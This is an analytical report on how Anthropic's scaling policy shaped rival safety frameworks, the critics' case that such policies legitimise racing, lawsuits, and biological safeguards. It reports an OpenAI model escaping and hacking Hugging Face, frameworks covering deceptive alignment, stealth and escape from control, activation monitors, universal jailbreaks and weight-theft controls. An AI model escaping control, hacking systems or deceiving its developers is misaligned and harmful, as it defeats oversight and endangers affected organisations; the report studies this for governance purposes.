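The next test is whether the practice lasted once it hurt the company's business. A practice that has never done so is still untested. A company passes if it keeps the practice even when this loses sales, delays a launch or gives an advantage to less careful rivals, and fails if it drops or reinterprets the practice once it becomes a constraint. DuPont's 1975 promise is a doubtful case. The company did eventually stop making CFCs, but it did not judge that the promise's condition had been met until it had found a profitable way to stop.

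Revising a practice is not necessarily a failure. Google added a 14-day grace period to its 90-day deadline in 2015, and under a change announced by Willis (2021) it began withholding technical details for 30 days when a fix arrived on time. It kept the 90-day deadline, so software makers remained under pressure. A useful test is to compare what the rule would require in a difficult case before and after the revision. A treaty can make a practice easier to maintain. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), no country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol.

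### Testing the net effect

A practice can pass all these tests and still have a bad net effect if the added competition creates more risk than the practice removes.

The end of CFCs had a downside of this kind. Falkner describes how companies racing to sell substitutes expanded production of HCFC-22, which still damages ozone, despite scientists' warnings in 1988. Another substitute, HFC-134a, turned out to be a more potent greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. The overall result was still very good for the ozone layer, which the United Nations weather agency described as on track to recover in the coming decades (WMO, 2025).

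Project Zero's net benefit is less certain. By July 2025 it had disclosed 95 flaws before users had a fix. The team argues that attackers skilled enough to use its reports could usually have found another way in. That is plausible, but the team is defending its own policy, and Google, which runs Project Zero, competes with some of the companies whose flaws it exposes.

The claim that the leader's net effect is positive would pass if independent estimates showed that safer practices removed more risk than competition added, even under assumptions unfavorable to the leader. Evidence that rivals would have moved just as fast without the leader would support the claim. The claim would fail if the leader's presence had clearly led rivals to release products sooner or attracted more money to the race, while their safeguards changed little.

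This is the hardest test because it requires a comparison with an industry in which the leader never existed. If the leader influenced every company, there is no unaffected group for comparison. King and Lenox faced a similar problem when they found that non-members improved faster after Responsible Care began. The program might have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it, or something else might have caused the change.

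Measuring the harm is also difficult. King and Lenox studied routine emissions partly because chemical accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. The catastrophes that most concern AI developers have not happened, and their absence could reflect good safeguards, weak models or luck. Any estimate of the net effect will have to rely on indirect evidence about how much safer each model became and how much sooner it arrived.

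## The spread of scaling policies to rival developers, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of the RSP. That timing fits OpenAI, which published its framework on December 18, 2023, three months after Anthropic, better than Google DeepMind, which published on May 17, 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Both are scaling policies, meaning published frameworks that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It is harder to judge how similar they are and how much Anthropic's example mattered, because METR and several governments were urging all three companies to do much the same thing.

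### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI was working on its framework well before December. It described the project on October 26, 2023, five weeks after the RSP took effect, in an update for the British AI safety summit (OpenAI, 2023). It may have started in response to the RSP, or it may have started earlier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. For example, a model was high-risk if it could help someone with only an introductory biology course create a biological threat. OpenAI planned to rate each model with and without its safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once the safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if every rating was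 high or lower. These were if-then commitments like Anthropic's, with different categories and a different scale.

Google DeepMind's first version was more tentative. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory, described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025, more than a year after Anthropic's policy took effect. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the framework set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

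The document was only six pages long. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critique, explained that Google DeepMind wanted a safety buffer to keep a model from crossing a critical level between rounds of tests. The company measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic's original policy had also used effective compute to schedule its tests. This shared detail is fairly unusual, which suggests that Google drew on Anthropic's policy, either directly or through other people's proposals.

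Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

Many companies published close to the deadline. Meta released a framework in February 2025, and xAI released a draft. On February 4, Google DeepMind (2025) issued version 2.0 of its framework, which added measures against deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) published a report on its progress toward the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, in which it cited its 2023 framework as a leading example.

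By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere. That was up from one policy in September 2023, but still fewer than the 16 companies that first signed at Seoul.

### How similar the frameworks are

METR identified nine common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, rules about testing, and arrangements for accountability and updates. METR also warned that some policies differ substantially. Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophes, and xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores.

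Policies can share all these elements and still require very different things. The table compares the latest published policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Element | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
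|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated research, plus some lower levels |
| Evaluations | Risk Reports every three to six months | Automated tests before each covered release, with deeper studies where needed | Early-warning tests before a new frontier model's first outside release, and again after major changes |
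| Weight security | ASL-3 controls, with more planned | Strict access limits and outside security audits at High; no standard yet for Critical | Levels based on RAND's security scale, with exceptions |
| Deployment safeguards | Classifiers that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
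| Conditions for halting | Mandatory delay only under stated conditions about rivals | No release at High without adequate safeguards; no further development at Critical until OpenAI sets a standard | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable; development can continue without deployment safeguards |
| Governance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and trust must approve some decisions | Leadership decides after advice from an internal group; the board can reverse decisions | Internal governance bodies judge whether the risk is acceptable |
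| Outside review | Mandatory in defined cases | When OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | When Google DeepMind thinks it appropriate |

The companies agree most closely about weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that give significant help with weapons to people with a basic technical background. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a model can meet the threshold even if other AI models already give the same help.

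The policies agree less about automated research. A doubling in the rate of AI progress meets Anthropic's threshold. To reach OpenAI's Critical level, a model must either be a superhuman research scientist or let the company make a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Judged by speed alone, a tripling in the rate of progress would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but that level only requires OpenAI to improve security, not to stop development.

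Both rivals have gone further than Anthropic on cybersecurity, since Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The policies have enough in common to support Anthropic's phrase "broadly similar", but that description omits large differences in when a company would have to stop.

### Copying or common cause

Several outside influences could have led companies to write these frameworks without copying Anthropic. In July 2023, two months before the RSP, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as one way of meeting them.

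METR, whose framework inspired Anthropic's policy, is a more direct common influence because it also promoted the idea to others. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI praised organizations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", but linked those words to a METR post dated a week after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI clearly knew about the idea, but the link does not show whether Anthropic's policy or METR's proposal persuaded it. METR has since written example frameworks and offered to advise developers, according to its *Published company policies*, so some of the common elements in its comparison may come from its own advice.

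The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its guidance, *Responsible capability scaling*, recommended processes for identifying, monitoring and reducing the risks of frontier AI, supported by internal accountability and outside checks. Google DeepMind used the guidance's term instead of Anthropic's when it announced its framework in May 2024. The company published the framework the week before the Seoul summit, where it planned to discuss the document.

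The Seoul pledge best explains when Meta, xAI and most of the others published their policies. They published within a short period, close to a deadline they had all accepted. A common cause would produce this pattern, so the timing gives little reason to think that each company was responding to Anthropic.

Anthropic may still have helped create that common cause. The British term "responsible capability scaling" closely resembles the name Anthropic had used a month earlier, and a working example from a leading company probably made the government's request seem more reasonable. But METR's own promotion of the idea could have had the same effect. Establishing Anthropic's share of the credit would require evidence from the officials who drafted the British guidance and the Seoul pledge.

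The best evidence of direct copying comes from later revisions. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Capabilities Reports, which record what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports, which assess the protections around it. OpenAI said in a footnote that adopting these reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In another footnote, it credited Meta's framework with helping to inform its criteria for which dangers to track. By April 2026 Google DeepMind was also citing Anthropic's policy, along with documents from the British government, METR, OpenAI and an industry group.

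Anthropic's claim to have encouraged its rivals is therefore reasonable but incomplete. Anthropic published its policy first, and OpenAI later adopted a recognizable part of its method. But the companies also learned from one another, and governments did much to spread such policies beyond the first three developers.

### What companies diluted or dropped

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework. In 2023 the company had planned to stop developing any model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, unless the company could reduce the risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths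 or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It continued to address persuasion through its rules for users and investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, did not list harmful manipulation among its four areas of concern in 2024, but version 3.1 of its framework has a critical level for it. OpenAI dropped this category while a close rival was adding it, which suggests that companies were not simply converging on the industry's best practice.

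OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It said that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that anyone building one would still face physical barriers such as obtaining nuclear material. It put autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and acquires resources without human help, on the same list because it thought it did not yet understand the danger well enough. These reasons are plausible, but a subject on the research list has no High or Critical level that automatically restricts a model.

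Another change weakened the rule on weapons. In 2023 a model was rated Critical if it enabled anyone, even someone without training, to create a known weapon of mass destruction. The 2025 version dropped this test from the Critical level for biological and chemical weapons. It kept two others, which ask whether a model helps an expert invent a highly dangerous new threat and whether it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment. A model that helps untrained people make known weapons would still need safeguards before release, but OpenAI would no longer have to halt development on that ground alone.

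OpenAI also softened its promises about outside checks. In 2023 it said that independent auditors would examine its evaluations and safeguards, at intervals that its Safety Advisory Group would choose. In 2025 it promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI did not include this change in its list of key changes, although it did disclose there that it was giving less priority to safety drills, which it had previously planned to hold at least once a year.

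Some of the revisions made the framework stronger. OpenAI had tested safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. It now called that method flawed and began to assess how well each safeguard worked. It also lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit serious flaws in "all software projects", an almost impossible standard. The new definition required a model to do this in many well-protected critical systems.

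Google DeepMind's changes were also mixed. Its 2024 critical level for autonomy, which covered a model that could rent hardware and run more copies of itself, no longer appears as a separate category in version 3.1. The framework now has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing and understand its own circumstances. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also describes a stricter security standard for misuse risks, with added protection against insiders and well-funded non-government groups.

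### Permission to relax when rivals do

The April 2025 revision also gave OpenAI a way to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. OpenAI can then adjust its requirements for that type of danger if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
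- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

The case for such a clause is that strict safeguards protect people less when an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. A terrorist refused by one chatbot could use another, while legitimate researchers would still face the restrictions. OpenAI presented its last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

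But the condition does not prevent the whole industry from becoming less careful. Suppose one company blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks only 50%. The first company could lower its rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI makes that judgment itself. If several companies reason this way, each may believe it adds little danger even though the combined increase is large.

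Google DeepMind has more room to relax its standards. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its framework treats the added risk from releasing its own model as probably low. It can also accept weaker security for its model weights than it recommends, if that security matches the level for comparable models. The passages that set out these exceptions do not commit Google DeepMind to announcing that it has used them or to remaining safer than its rivals.

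The exceptions are narrower for automated research. Google DeepMind can still compare its security with that of other companies, but its listed reasons for accepting a deployment do not include rivals' safeguards. This distinction makes sense because a freely available rival model might reduce the additional harm from another chatbot that helps with weapons, but it would not make Google's own research systems less likely to escape control.

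OpenAI also considers the risk from rivals' models when it decides whether its ordinary safeguards are sufficient, so a careless competitor can affect its decisions even outside the special clause. Anthropic's policy had a similar footnote about less careful developers before its 2026 rewrite, so companies may have been sharing exceptions as well as safeguards.

### Frameworks become a legal requirement

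California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet related, binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules in May. It depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not, and the two can define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. These laws make published frameworks more likely to last, but they make a framework weaker evidence that a company is following Anthropic's example. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, it asked California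 to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026). The timing suggests that the incident influenced OpenAI more than any rival's policy did.

### OpenAI's framework under pressure

OpenAI's promise to halt faced its hardest test so far that same month. On August 7 the company determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so in time.

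OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did instead. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and paused many other Astra tasks until they could meet stricter security requirements. Some Astra training and testing continued under those requirements. Whether this counted as the promised halt depends on whether the new controls met the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

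OpenAI began to require detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff were expected to pause the monitored activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. The company estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work.

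The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Having a written framework had not ensured that OpenAI monitored the right system. The later pause is good evidence that the company was willing to make sacrifices for safety, but it does not show how much of that willingness came from the framework and how much from the embarrassment of a real breach.

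OpenAI's 2023 framework had made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for testing models and sending monthly reports to the company's leaders and board. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report, saying the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. It was the first OpenAI model to be designated Critical, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release. The most consequential threshold in OpenAI's framework that year was therefore one that Anthropic's policy did not contain and that OpenAI had made easier to reach in 2025.

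OpenAI had announced in August that it would change the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's broader approach, which covers research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behavior, and after release it tries to prevent misuse and misaligned behavior on a larger scale. The 2023 framework was narrower, since most of its detailed rules concerned the ratings a model needed for release or further development.

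Outside review expanded at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. The pilot's protocols cover secure on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication of the findings. If OpenAI continues the arrangement, it will go well beyond the optional outside testing in its 2025 framework.

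## The objection that the policy makes racing respectable

People who wanted AI companies to stop building more powerful models feared that the spread of policies for careful scaling would make it respectable to continue. The dispute peaked in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the RSP and shortly before the Bletchley summit. Much of it took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers debate strategy.

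### The argument against scaling policies

The objection begins with the word "scaling". In *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* (2023), METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote that it did not want such policies to be "unduly burdensome" or to hold up safe development, which made scaling the default. Critics thought the phrase "responsible scaling" assumed that companies could scale responsibly and left only the manner open to debate.

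Simeon Campos, founder of the AI risk organization SaferAI, made this case a week before the summit. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023), he predicted that the framework would be "negative by default". He believed that a company at ASL-3 could not rule out a 1% risk of human extinction, and thought "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name in that case. He proposed calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

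He also thought that the framework understated the danger and let companies promise a lot while delivering little. A minister who believes that companies have the problem under control has less reason to legislate. Another critic worried that supporters were defending an ideal policy, with specific tests and clear consequences, and that policymakers would assume companies' much vaguer documents had the same virtues. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, recalled that the prospects for aggressive regulation had been "roughly at their peak" when the policies appeared (Karnofsky, 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), which made the worry urgent.

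The objection also holds that the policy puts the burden of proof on critics. The developer writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Scaling continues until a test detects one of the listed dangers, so a critic who fears something else has to show that it is real. Campos wanted companies to start from established risk management, and he thought the policies lacked some of its core components. In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defense of the policies, one critic feared that the demand for concrete proposals would draw attention to whatever researchers could already measure and produce "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself".

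Finally, the policies needed researchers to design tests for dangerous capabilities and funders to pay for them, which left those people with less time and money to campaign for a pause.

In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, calls Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company". She argues that it does the same harm as its rivals by trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and further harm by popularizing the idea that a company can do this safely.

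Much of the objection depends on whether governments were ready to impose binding limits in 2023. A voluntary alternative could have done great damage by displacing such limits, but it had little to displace if governments weren't ready to impose them.

### The case for a conditional pause

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote the best-known defense of scaling policies, *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), and disclosed in it that he had helped draft Anthropic's RSP. He welcomed campaigns for a pause but thought they lacked a coherent policy. He considered scaling policies a concrete one and a necessary first step, and warned that they might fail without public support.

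One critic would have been more sympathetic if supporters had also said plainly they would welcome a moratorium, a global cap on computing power or a licensing system. Hubinger agreed, and said he did not think scaling policies were all the world needed.

Karnofsky's position was also closer to the critics' than the argument's tone suggested. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) described a pause that would cover general improvements to AI, the production of specialized hardware and important advances in algorithms. The pause would end only when developers knew how to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would resume before they went beyond that point. He thought it plausible that this cycle should last for decades. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

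Karnofsky nevertheless promoted scaling policies because he thought more people would agree to a conditional pause than to an immediate one. For example, a legislator who considers current AI harmless might still agree that companies should stop if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. He expected this broader agreement to make good regulation easier to achieve.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, expected them to help even before any law was passed. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that policies like Anthropic's created urgency around protective measures and made a pause more likely if companies could not finish those measures in time. But he did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation, and he explained that when he spoke of reducing risk tenfold, he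 meant with international regulation.

METR's proposal also contained an exception. A company could keep scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The exception made the promise to pause more realistic, but it also allowed a company to keep scaling when competition was most dangerous.

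The two sides thus disagreed mainly about whether conditional promises would lead to binding limits or take their place.

### How the predictions fared

Christiano's prediction about urgency has held up fairly well. According to Karnofsky, the RSP was the main reason Anthropic's researchers prioritized classifiers, and it gave departments with different priorities a common goal. Karnofsky was defending a project he had led, but he was not sure the result justified all the effort. He also worried that the policy's focus on protecting model weights had led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security.

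The prediction about regulation came half true. Safety frameworks became a legal requirement, but Karnofsky saw no law that came close to requiring a pause under stated conditions, which was what most interested people who wanted a pause. In February 2026 Hubinger, who had written the main defense of RSPs, conceded in a comment on Karnofsky's post that people should now "downweight the theory of change" for them. He had always said that their value depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

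Hubinger may have been too pessimistic. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that Democrats, who won back Congress in November, were stressing the need to regulate AI. But she also reported that hacks of companies and government websites by AI agents had increased public concern. If a strict law follows, those hacks may deserve more credit than the voluntary policies.

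Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies. He did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of one. OpenAI's partial pause that August is the nearest thing to a counterexample.

Campos was also right to warn about overselling. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Hubinger replied that his earlier remarks were about what the policy required at the time, not whether Anthropic might change it. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages and then uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the promise. The comparison shows why people felt misled, although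 the RSP had always allowed for revision.

Habryka had also predicted that Anthropic would change its planned standard for security against state-backed hackers before having to meet it. The company did so in February 2026. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that standard in time without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree.

The evidence on the burden of proof is mixed. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without waiting for proof of danger. At higher thresholds, however, an unfavorable finding would have required a costly pause. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. His account supports the critics' view that a developer should not be the only judge of its own thresholds, and it is unusually credible because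 he had little reason to volunteer it.

The effect on talent is harder to establish. Habryka thought the choice to pursue conditional commitments had influenced where AI safety researchers worked more than any other decision had, and he guessed that about 60% of talent and funding had gone to plans of that kind. A member of METR's staff replied that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter listed more than a dozen employees who had been involved in AI safety for years. The disagreement was partly about who counts as a safety researcher, and neither side had figures for the whole field.

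Another participant told Habryka that his "perspective on RSPs aged better than mine", but still disagreed with significant parts of his argument. Sixteen companies signed on to if-then commitments at Seoul, and OpenAI's framework still contains a conditional halt, so Habryka went too far when he wrote that no company or country had signed on to such commitments.

The critics' preferred strategy had not obviously done better by early 2026. A defender of the policies argued that weak political support for slowing AI counted even more against campaigns for an immediate pause than against the policies. Habryka answered that he had never expected much support, and that support in 2026 was about what he had forecast in 2023, or slightly higher. Seven months later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower AI development, all within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful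 CEOs hit the brakes*).

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The dispute reached a much larger audience on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, despite its own warnings that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also object to its use of "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and public support.

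About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026). They included Elmore and other PauseAI leaders, Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This range of signatories makes the statement weak evidence that Anthropic's policy has made racing respectable, because people who want AI companies to stop and people who want them to go faster can distrust Anthropic for different reasons.

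Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported three specific charges from the organizers:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened the RSP in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the RSP is correct, but the signatories' claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" does not fit this change, because Anthropic announced the new policy publicly and Karnofsky published a long defense of it the same day. Amodei denies that his strategy is to race to be first.

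Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, offered a more demanding test of Anthropic's conduct in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argued that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". Applying this test means examining what Anthropic asks governments to do, which is easier to check than what it prevents.

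In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal. He thought the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules.

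Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's existing proposals as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing AI were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. That is a reasonable reading. The episode supports the critics better than the RSP's text does, because Anthropic was proposing weak binding limits while lawmakers were considering stronger ones.

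### The lawsuit over company leaders' warnings

Six days before the statement appeared, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson reported that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

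The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and quote the companies' executives on the dangers of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of November 13, no court had ruled on these allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

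The suit complicates the claim that Anthropic makes racing respectable. The plaintiffs did not treat Anthropic differently because of its safety policy, and they cited executives' warnings as a reason to stop the companies. A company's warnings about its own product may reassure some people, but they also give its opponents arguments to use against it.

Companies that slow down together face legal trouble. In September, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit illustrates why Christiano and others thought voluntary promises needed legal backing.

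### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The critics make two claims that need different evidence. The record supports the weaker one, that scaling policies failed to stop a dangerous race. Companies kept building more powerful models, no law required a conditional pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky answers that he never believed the policies could make AI risk very low by themselves. That is a fair reply to anyone who judges the policies by his goals, but less fair to people who relied on what Anthropic's employees told them.

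The stronger claim is that the policies made things worse than they would otherwise have been. For legislation, this means governments would have adopted stricter limits if companies had not offered voluntary policies. The British government did promote "responsible capability scaling" just before Bletchley, when interest in regulation was high. But Habryka himself expected little political support in 2023, which counts against the idea that strict limits were achievable.

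American policy since then also has other explanations. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described how six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. A critic could cite this as proof that promises still substitute for law, but Swenson attributes President Trump's support for rapid AI development to his wish to stay ahead of China, a wish that would have favored voluntary promises even if Anthropic had never written a policy.

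Habryka's most specific evidence of harm comes from conversations he recalled having with people who work on AI safety. He told them that racing China made little sense because Chinese spies would steal the most powerful models. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft, so it must be possible. If he remembers these conversations correctly, a promise that Anthropic could not keep made racing look safer than it was. Another participant, who had discussed AI security with funders and policy specialists, could not recall anyone mentioning the RSP. The policy may therefore have misled some safety advocates without affecting the wider debate much. The evidence that it prevented a stricter law is even weaker.

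## Rivals' biological safeguards after Anthropic activated ASL-3

Safeguards against biological weapons are a better test of Anthropic's influence than scaling policies, because a company can publish a policy without changing its products. Several rivals had such safeguards in place by the summer of 2025 and published details of how they worked.

### What Anthropic switched on

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers that screened requests and answers covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold in Anthropic's policy also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

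Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. It focused on these because it expected that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make and use a biological weapon.

Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

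Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and the company could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says Anthropic might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The company also hoped the detailed report would help other companies build similar protections.

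### What rivals did, and when

OpenAI already had a comparable safeguard. When it launched o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it described a new monitor, an AI model that reasons about whether an answer is biologically or chemically dangerous and can block it. OpenAI had judged both models below its High level for biology, so its framework did not require the monitor. But OpenAI repeated a warning from its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

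| Date in 2025 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 | OpenAI | Warns that its models are close to the High level for biology |
| April 16 | OpenAI | Launches o3 and o4-mini with a monitor that can block dangerous answers |
| May 22 | Anthropic | Activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| June 18 | OpenAI | Says it expects upcoming models to reach High |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT Agent as High, its first model in that category for biology |
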